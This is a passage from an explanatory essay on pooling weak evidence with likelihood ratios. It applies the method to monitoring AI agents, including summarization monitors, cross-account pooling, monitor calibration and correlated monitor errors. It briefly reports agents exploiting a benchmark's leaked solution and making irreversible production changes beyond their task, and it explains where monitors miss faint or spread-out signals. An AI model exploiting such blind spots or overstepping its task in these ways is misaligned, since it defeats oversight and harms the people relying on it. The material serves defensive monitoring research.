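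A monitor that adds up small suspicions and never subtracts anything would give rising scores on harmless records. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) explains why for a statistical method that detects groups of accounts acting together. A measure of suspicion that can't be negative has a positive average even when nothing is wrong, so its sum rises as harmless observations accumulate. One solution is to subtract the average for harmless cases. Likelihood ratios correct for this automatically. In the example with unusual steps, each unusual step multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 1.5 and each ordinary step multiplies them by 0.875. If a monitor ignored the ordinary steps, the odds would eventually become high on every long run, including harmless ones.

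No published study appears to vary the number of weak signals in a transcript while keeping their strength fixed, so it is unknown how close monitors come to the results for counting in the table above. An experiment could insert mildly unusual steps into ordinary runs at known rates and check whether a monitor's accuracy rises with the length of the run as it should. It would also have to ask the monitor about each step individually, to distinguish how well the monitor combines evidence from how well it reads each step.

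### Evidence spread over many transcripts

Some misconduct leaves no trace in any single transcript. If a model tells people what they want to hear, each answer may look fine, and the flattery shows only when someone with the opposite opinion asks the same question. Xu tested whether monitors could detect a data leak that shows up only when two runs are compared. Models that had to imagine the second run scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, and the reply they imagined matched the real one only 1.2% of the time. They scored 65.8% when Xu supplied a real second run, and 90.0% when Xu also gave them a rule telling them to compare the two replies. When the same procedure was used to detect flattery, the models averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

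Two runs are enough only if the system always gives the same reply in the same situation. If its behaviour is partly random, the monitor has to compare frequencies, and small differences in frequency take many observations to detect. Suppose again that unusual steps are more frequent by ε under bad conduct. Over n steps, the expected difference in their number is nε, while the random variation in that number grows only in proportion to √n. Relative to the noise, the signal is therefore proportional to

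nε / √n = ε√n

The number of steps n needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/ε², where ε is the difference between the two rates. With rates of 20% and 30%, 100 steps allow a balanced accuracy of 88%. With rates of 20% and 21%, about the same accuracy takes 10,000 steps. Xu proves the corresponding result for a monitor that runs a system repeatedly under two conditions and compares the outcomes. Few runs have 10,000 steps, so evidence this weak has to come from many transcripts. The observations also have to be independent, because 10,000 steps that share one quirk of the software provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent steps.

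An error in Xu's study shows how a reader who checks cases one at a time can miss a pattern. In an early version of the test, Xu wrote the correct and leaked values by hand, and two leading models checked all 40 pairs and found nothing that would give the leak away. A count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. An imbalance that large would occur by chance about once in 37,000 times. A monitor could have beaten chance by flagging large numbers. After Xu corrected the mistake, three of the study's original findings no longer held.

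*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for such patterns by comparing groups of runs instead of scoring each run. It summarises every action without the details of the task, places similar actions close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group has more actions than the others. A person then examines a few examples from each area.

One of Zhong and colleagues' cases was a coding benchmark where a project's version history accidentally contained the solution. When they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent consulting that history, it called the step routine, as such steps usually are. It recognised the problem only after receiving the description of the bug the agent was supposed to fix. On the map, however, the 79 actions of this kind stood out clearly, although they were only 2% of one model's 4,006 actions. A reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order typically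 reached a confirmed problem within about four actions. A reviewer going in random order needed between 6 and 91 on average, depending on the benchmark.

The method needs a group of models to compare. If every model had consulted the history equally often, no area would have stood out. The method also misses behaviour that occurs only once or twice, because it is too rare to form a cluster. Many distinctive patterns are harmless differences in working style, so Zhong and colleagues leave the final judgment to a person.

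A second approach is to summarise. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system Anthropic built to monitor models that operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and a single request doesn't show which. The system condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report for a human reviewer, describing the overall pattern and citing examples.

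Human raters found 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough to judge harm, and 98% complete enough. But the raters compared each summary with a single interaction. A detail that seems unimportant in one interaction may matter because it recurs in fifty others, so the summaries are most likely to omit faint clues. Hierarchical summaries still seem to help overall. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), they improved monitoring, and they helped the newer of two Claude models more.

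Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, pool evidence across user accounts. An ordinary monitor gives each conversation a suspicion score. Their system also groups similar conversations from different accounts, and when the sum of the highest scores in a group passes a threshold, a model reads the suspicious conversations together. They tested it on harmful projects hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. With 1.47% of harmless conversations flagged, pooling caught 65.8% of the projects, compared with 55% for the best monitor that judged each conversation separately. The advantage narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large.

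The system also flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose at first but levelled off as the conversation grew longer. This is weak evidence that the monitor, an older model called GPT-4.1 mini, uses evidence better when software has selected it and placed it side by side than when it is scattered through one long text. The rate may also have levelled off because the earlier and later parts of a conversation differ in how much they reveal.

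### What many mild flags are worth

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate raises many false alarms when nearly everything it checks is harmless. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, 272 harmful conversations are mixed with 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-alarm rate of 1.47% produces 400 false alarms. *PreAct-Bench* gives the example of a monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If 8% of cases are bad, only 44% of its flags are correct.

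That 8% is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, and misbehaviour by AI agents seems to be much rarer. According to SecurityBrief, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. Unless the monitor missed many cases, fewer than 1 run in 10,000 involved misbehaviour. At that rate, only about 1 in 1,100 flags from the monitor with 90% accuracy would be correct.

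Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 is bad, and that a monitor puts a mild flag on 2% of the steps in harmless runs and 3% of the steps in bad ones. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as the faint fraud clues, and each step without a flag has a ratio of 0.97/0.98, just under 0.99. The table shows what a human overseer should conclude about a run of 500 steps if the steps are independent. The last column is for when 1 run in 100 is bad.

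| Mild flags in 500 steps | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a bad run, prior 1 in 10,000 | Probability of a bad run, prior 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 20 | 24 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 13% | 94% |

A harmless run of this length has ten flags on average, so a count of ten is slight evidence that nothing is wrong, though it may alarm an overseer. Twenty flags are real evidence of misbehaviour, but the run is still almost certainly harmless because only 100 in a million runs are bad. Among a million runs, about 12 of the bad ones would have twenty or more flags, as would about 3,100 harmless ones by chance. An overseer who investigated every run with that many flags would find one bad run for every 260 or so examined.

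Pooling evidence across runs can expose a bad account even when no single run does. A bad run has 15 flags on average, but a run with 15 flags has only a 0.03% probability of being bad. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 is bad and that a bad account misbehaves in all its runs. If an account has ten runs with 15 flags each, the ten likelihood ratios of about 3.0 multiply to about 65,000, and the probability that the account is bad rises to 87%. An overseer who reviewed the runs one at a time would have dismissed all ten, and each dismissal would have been reasonable given the evidence in that run.

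The calculation assumes that the overseer knows how strong a warning a mild flag is, which varies between monitors. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of problems in 2,904 coding runs from 1 to 10. In one run, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also launched a full production process, which made hard-to-reverse changes to the company's data. A more elaborate process, which also used models, produced the reference rating of 8. GPT-5.5 gave the run a 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave the run a 2. A 2 from one monitor can therefore be a stronger warning than a 5 from another, and adding up their raw scores would give the wrong total.

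Flags from several monitors on the same run can't be multiplied as if they were independent either, because the monitors' errors can be correlated. Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of different Claude models, and 0.76 between those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. By the formula for related reports, two monitors with a correlation of 0.78 provide only as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging scores from different companies' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because the models' biases partly cancelled out.

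The 87% figure also assumes that all honest accounts raise mild flags at the same rate. Suppose that 1 honest account in 100 is used for an unusual project, such as authorised security testing, which raises its rate of mild flags from 2% to 3%. These accounts outnumber the bad ones by 100 to 1 and their flags follow the same pattern, so the probability that the account is bad falls from 87% to about 1%. More mild flags would not help, because the TV between these two kinds of account is 0. The overseer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a description of the project or a conversation with the person who runs it.

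## What makes models pool evidence better?

Reasoning and access to code remove most of the error in combining evidence when the prompt states how strong each item is, but real documents don't include this information. Most systems put every document into one prompt and ask a model for its conclusion, so the model has to interpret the evidence and combine it at the same time. An overseer who knows how strong a mild flag is as evidence can instead do the multiplication in a spreadsheet.

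### Let the model read and a program add

Wu recommends separating the two jobs. A model reads each source alone and fills in a form with four fields, which Wu calls an evidence tuple:

- the conclusion that the source supports, if any
- a reliability bucket, which is a rough grade of how far to trust this reading
- the reason for the conclusion
- where the evidence came from

A fixed formula then combines the forms. If the verdict looks wrong, a person can trace it back to the reading responsible. The formula can also return no verdict when the evidence is too thin, whereas a model required to give a conclusion will usually give one anyway.

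The bucket depends on things a program can check, such as whether the source is long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason grounded in the text. It doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, which Wu considers badly calibrated. Using past cases with known outcomes, one can count how often sources in each bucket support a conclusion when it is true (α) and when it is false (β). Support from a source in that bucket then has a likelihood ratio of α/β. This ratio comes from outcomes rather than from the model's own likelihoods, which can be too inaccurate for exact calculation.

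### Two votes out of three, and two out of six

Many systems that already read sources separately combine the results by counting votes, and accept a conclusion once enough sources support it. Wu shows that such a threshold demands less evidence the more sources the system reads. Suppose that a source supports a conclusion 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Support then has a ratio of 4.5. A source that could have supported the conclusion but didn't has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, so its silence is evidence against. With a prior of 20%, the prior odds are 1/4. If two of three sources support the conclusion, the posterior odds are

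1/4 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 1/8 = 0.63

and the probability is 39%. If two of six support it, four sources are silent instead of one. The odds fall to 0.0012 and the probability to 0.1%. A vote count treats the two cases as equal.

| Sources read | Probability if exactly two support it | Votes needed for more than 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 2 |
| 3 | 39% | 3 |
| 4 | 7% | 3 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 12 | below 0.001% | 8 |

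Wu calls this count-scale drift. If a rule requires k votes and the system reads n sources, the rule accepts a conclusion as soon as its log-odds reach

prior log-odds + k × log(α/β) + (n − k) × log[(1 − α)/(1 − β)]

The last logarithm is negative, so each additional source lowers the bar by the same amount. The bar falls faster for more reliable readers, because their silence is stronger evidence. With α at 95% and β at 5%, every silent source should divide the odds by 19, but a vote count leaves this out. The same error occurs when fraud software adds up points for each warning sign, and when doctors score a panel of medical tests by the number of positive results.

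Information missing from a source is evidence only if the source could have included it. A passage that a search system never retrieved provides no such evidence, so it need not cause drift. Some omissions are also stronger evidence than others. If the model may name only one reason per source, a source with a different reason counts more heavily against a conclusion than a source with no reason.

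Giving better sources more weight doesn't solve the problem unless the weights match the strength of the evidence. Wu works at the software company Atlassian on a system that reads up to 25 recorded conversations to explain, for example, why a sales deal was lost. The system gives each source a weight of 0, 0.3 or 1.0, and accepts a reason when the weights add up to at least 1.0. Suppose two grades of source both get a weight of 0.3, but support from the lower grade has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 and support from the higher grade has a ratio of 3. Four lower-grade sources total 1.2 and pass, with a combined ratio of about 6.6. Three higher-grade sources total 0.9 and fail, with a combined ratio of 27. Changing the threshold can't correct this, because the weaker evidence has the higher total.

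Wu's alternative is to start from the prior log-odds and add the log likelihood ratios of all the sources, including silent ones. Sources that share an origin form a block, and the program multiplies the total of a block of m sources by 1/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where ρ is their correlation. When all the sources in a block agree, this is the same as the earlier formula for related reports. The main problem with telling a model to count each source once is that it discards nearly independent reports, and Wu's discount avoids this. Wu presents the discount as an approximation, and it undervalues blocks whose sources disagree. In the test by Shao and colleagues, three reports from one source that split two to one were worth exactly one report, but under this discount they would count as 0.63 of a report if ρ is 0.3.

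Wu derived this formula but did not deploy it. The published results all come from the running system, which uses hand-set weights, so they don't test the formula, and they are weak evidence even for separate reading. On 33 test cases, separate reading with a fallback to the most common reasons had a precision of 77%, compared with 65% for a single prompt with all the sources. But it found only 55% of the correct reasons, while the single prompt found 61%, and both had an F1 score of 0.614. The test also left out every case in which the sources didn't reveal a reason, so it couldn't measure the benefit of being able to give no verdict.

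### What separate reading loses

A formula that adds up scores for separate pieces of evidence can't recover a connection that the model missed when scoring them. In Edwards's murder example, the suspect is left-handed according to one report, and the blow came from the left according to another. Neither report incriminates him much on its own, so a model that reads them separately scores both close to zero, and the sum is also close to zero. Fraud files contain many such pairs, like a change of address followed by a request for a new card.

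Wu accepts this drawback and recommends a single prompt when the sources are few, of similar quality and undisputed. The system also gives each reader a summary of earlier sources to help it notice some links between them. With these summaries, the share of correct reasons the system found in the 33 test cases rose from 42% to 46%, which could easily be chance. The summaries also make the readings depend on one another, so the program has to discount them. Monitors that read a transcript in blocks involve the same tradeoff, since larger blocks preserve more links but make a single message easier to overlook.

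Two forecasting systems divide the work in a similar way. In one, *LEAP* (2026, unrelated to the *LEAPS* benchmark), the model interprets one piece of evidence at a time and code does the rest. The system asks the model for each judgement several times and shrinks the likelihood ratio further towards 1 the less the answers agree, which is a sensible protection against overstated ratios. On questions with a single right answer, it also discounts items that favour the same option. This protects against double counting, but it discounts independent items just as much, so ten independent fraud clues would lose weight merely because they agree.

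The way a system asks a model to judge the strength of evidence also matters. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a model that had to state the log likelihood ratio directly gave inflated numbers that often had the wrong sign. The model did better when it rated, from 0 to 10, how typical an observation would be if the event were going to happen and how typical it would be if it weren't. The limited scale prevents extreme answers, but a weak clue may get the same rating in both cases and so have no effect.

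### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Adding up likelihood ratios requires someone to define the hypotheses in advance, which is hard for a question like what a particular customer wants. Developers can instead train a model to pool the evidence itself. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Communications* in 2026), using a task for which they could calculate the best possible answer.

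In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then learns which one the traveller chose. Each of the 624 travellers has fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, which the model must infer from the choices. A program called the Bayesian Assistant starts with equal probabilities for all 624 sets of preferences and applies Bayes' rule after every choice. On new flights, it predicts the traveller's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 36% or 37% after one round and 37% or 38% after five, so they learned almost nothing from the additional choices. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, explain that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, for example that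 everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each model. One learned from a teacher that always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. The other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. They trained the models only on flights, but also tested them on hotels and on a simulated web shop with real products. The table shows the final accuracy of Gemma 2 9B.

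| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Llama and Qwen models did better on all three tasks when trained on the Bayesian's guesses than on correct answers, although Qwen's advantage was only 3 points in the web shop. The Bayesian's guesses are sometimes wrong, but they always follow from the evidence, so a model can learn to reproduce them. After one round, the evidence often favours a flight that the traveller won't choose. Training on the correct answer then teaches the model that a sound inference was wrong and that it should have known something the evidence didn't reveal.

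When 500 real people took the place of the simulated travellers, models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses predicted their choices better than the Assistant itself did. The Assistant's exact calculation assumes that people always choose according to their preferences, and the participants sometimes didn't. Exact calculation also did worse than an approximation with the overstated fraud clues, again because its inputs were wrong.

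This result does not yet show that training helps models pool many faint clues. The flight task has only five choices, and each one rules out every set of preferences that would have led to a different flight, so its likelihood is 1 or 0 under each hypothesis. The models learned to keep using new evidence after the first round, which is necessary for pooling 200 clues but may not be enough. The study also trained only small models, none of which had learned to reason at length.

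*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* studies the same models and finds that Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time after training on the Assistant's guesses, and 69% after training on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version. When the guess-trained version disagreed with the Assistant, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice over its third, which suggests it had also learned which cases were close.

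The researchers then read each version's beliefs about the traveller from its internal activity and calculated the best recommendation given those beliefs. This raised agreement only from 84% to 86% for the version trained on guesses, but from 69% to 78% for the other, so the other version held information it didn't use. When the researchers altered the internal beliefs, the recommendations mostly changed as they should in the version trained on guesses, but did so hardly more often than chance in the other. The remaining errors of the version trained on guesses therefore seem to come from pooling the evidence into beliefs rather than from turning those beliefs into a choice.

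Another approach is to reward accurate probabilities directly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 8B a reward of 1 − (p − p*)², where p is the model's probability and p* the correct one. The evidence was a table of past cases, a weather description or a clinical note. The model's probabilities became more accurate with all three types of evidence. Its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate chat, where it couldn't see the probability it had given. Rewarding good decisions instead improved the decisions but left the probabilities almost as inaccurate as before. Dividing the training equally between the two rewards improved both.

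A developer who rewards a monitor only for flagging the right runs may get good flags but badly calibrated suspicion scores. Those scores would be unsuitable for adding up across an account's runs.

### Shuffling the evidence

If the order of the items in a file carries no information, a developer can give the model several shuffled versions and average its answers. The equation from Chlon and colleagues implies that, in this case, averaging never increases the average divergence from the correct probabilities.

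Averaging a model's answers over different orderings of the evidence removes only the errors that vary with the order. A model that forgets according to Kawada and Kellis's formula gives 66% instead of the correct 37% on the ten equal fraud clues in every order, so its average is also 66%. If the clues differ in strength, shuffling puts each one last in some orderings, where it has more influence, but the model still forgets most of the evidence and nearly all of the prior.

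Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) measured how much shuffling helps, and its drawbacks, in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*. Decision models choose from a list of options in a single pass, without writing any text. The study varied the order of the options, not the evidence, so its results are only a guide to the effects of shuffling evidence. The researchers applied each remedy to the same small model and tested it on seven datasets. In the table, the "gap" is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order tested.

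| Remedy | Average accuracy | Gap in points | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 | – |
| Correct for favoured positions | 67.9% | 12.5 | a few extra passes to measure them |
| Train on four different orders | 67.7% | 9.5 | 4 times the training |
| Average 2 shuffles | 68.3% | 7.0 | 2 passes per question |
| Average 4 shuffles | 68.5% | 5.0 | 4 passes |
| Average 8 shuffles | 68.7% | 3.5 | 8 passes |
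| Encode each option separately | 60.5% | 0 | about 3 times the training |
| Tree attention | 67.9% | 0 | 1.2 times the training |

Applying the same correction for favoured positions to every question failed because the model's preferences varied from question to question. Averaging worked steadily but slowly, and it takes more computation as the text gets longer. On long documents, eight shuffles increased the typical response time from 0.4 to 3.3 seconds. A bank that shuffled a 300-page file eight times would pay to process 2,400 pages.

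### Networks that ignore order

Tree attention changes the network so that the order of the options can't affect the answer. Each option becomes a separate branch, whose words can attend to the question and to one another but not to the other options. Every branch starts at the same position number, so no option comes before another. A final token then collects information from all the branches. One pass is enough, and on long documents the method took 0.6 seconds.

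Encoding the options separately also makes their order irrelevant, but the model then encodes each option without the question. This lowered accuracy from 68% to 44% on questions such as "which of these is not a mammal?" Wu's readers are told what to look for, so they should lose less accuracy.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026) uses similar masking to rank films and books for recommendations. The rankings were almost perfectly stable and competitive in quality, but choosing between films is a different task from adding up clues. If every clue had its own branch, the model could not use one clue to interpret another, so it would miss the left-handed suspect again. The final token would also have to recover the number of clues from an average. Restarting the position numbers at every example, as Chlon and colleagues did, also slightly reduced accuracy.

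Large models may need these remedies less. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with one relevant document among twenty, as in the original test of the lost-in-the-middle effect. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B, but 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in the original test was 22 points, although with different questions. Position had almost no effect on models in reasoning mode, but they used more computation. English results don't always hold in other languages. On multiple-choice questions with brief reasoning, moving the right answer changed GPT-5.2's score by up to 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. These tests measure whether a model finds the right answer, so a model could pass them and still give the last clue too much weight.

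### Testing a pooling system

A tester can find out which step a remedy has fixed by starting with a case with a known answer and changing one thing at a time. The table starts from the account with a 1% prior and ten independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The correct answer for that case is 37%.

| Change | Correct answer | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty clues instead of ten | 97% | no change: the system averages |
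| Ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5 | 6% | no change: it counts clues without weighing them |
| Reverse order | 37% | any change: order affects the answer |
| All ten clues repeat one report | 1.5% | no change: it double counts |
| Ten further checks that find nothing | 13% | no change: it ignores silence |

The last row assumes checks like the one for logins in the early hours of the morning, which occur in 30% of fraudulent accounts and 20% of honest ones. Each check that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.8. The order test also needs a version with clues of different strengths. With ten equal clues, a system that overweights the latest item could still give the same answer in any order.

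Sun and colleagues' benchmark varies how many features a model has to consider. The model sees a table of past cases and estimates the probability of an outcome in a new case, where the correct value ranges from 2% to 98%. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors with zero features or one, but such models began to make errors with three and made more with five. Some of these errors may have been reasonable, because the prompt didn't mention that the outcome depended only on how many features were present. The models did better under a rule that gave each combination of features its own probability. The researchers also averaged each model's probabilities over five shuffled tables before scoring them, which hides order effects, so a test of pooling should report the result for each order.

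The tester should also check calibration separately for each number of items of evidence. Suppose a system gives every file in a test a 50% probability of fraud, and half the files contain 5 clues while the other half contain 50. If 30% of the 5-clue files and 70% of the 50-clue files turn out to be fraudulent, the system is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 percentage points on each group.

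Wu proposes a related check for count-scale drift but has not run it. If a vote threshold drifts, the share of accepted conclusions that are correct should fall as the number of sources rises. The comparison has to account for the possibility that the conclusion is true more often in files with many sources than in files with few. Because the system stores its forms, a tester could also apply vote counting, noisy-OR and the sum of log-odds to the same readings without rerunning the model.

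Such tests need far more than 33 cases. Measuring a frequency near 37% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 cases, so a test with five different numbers of clues needs about 2,000.
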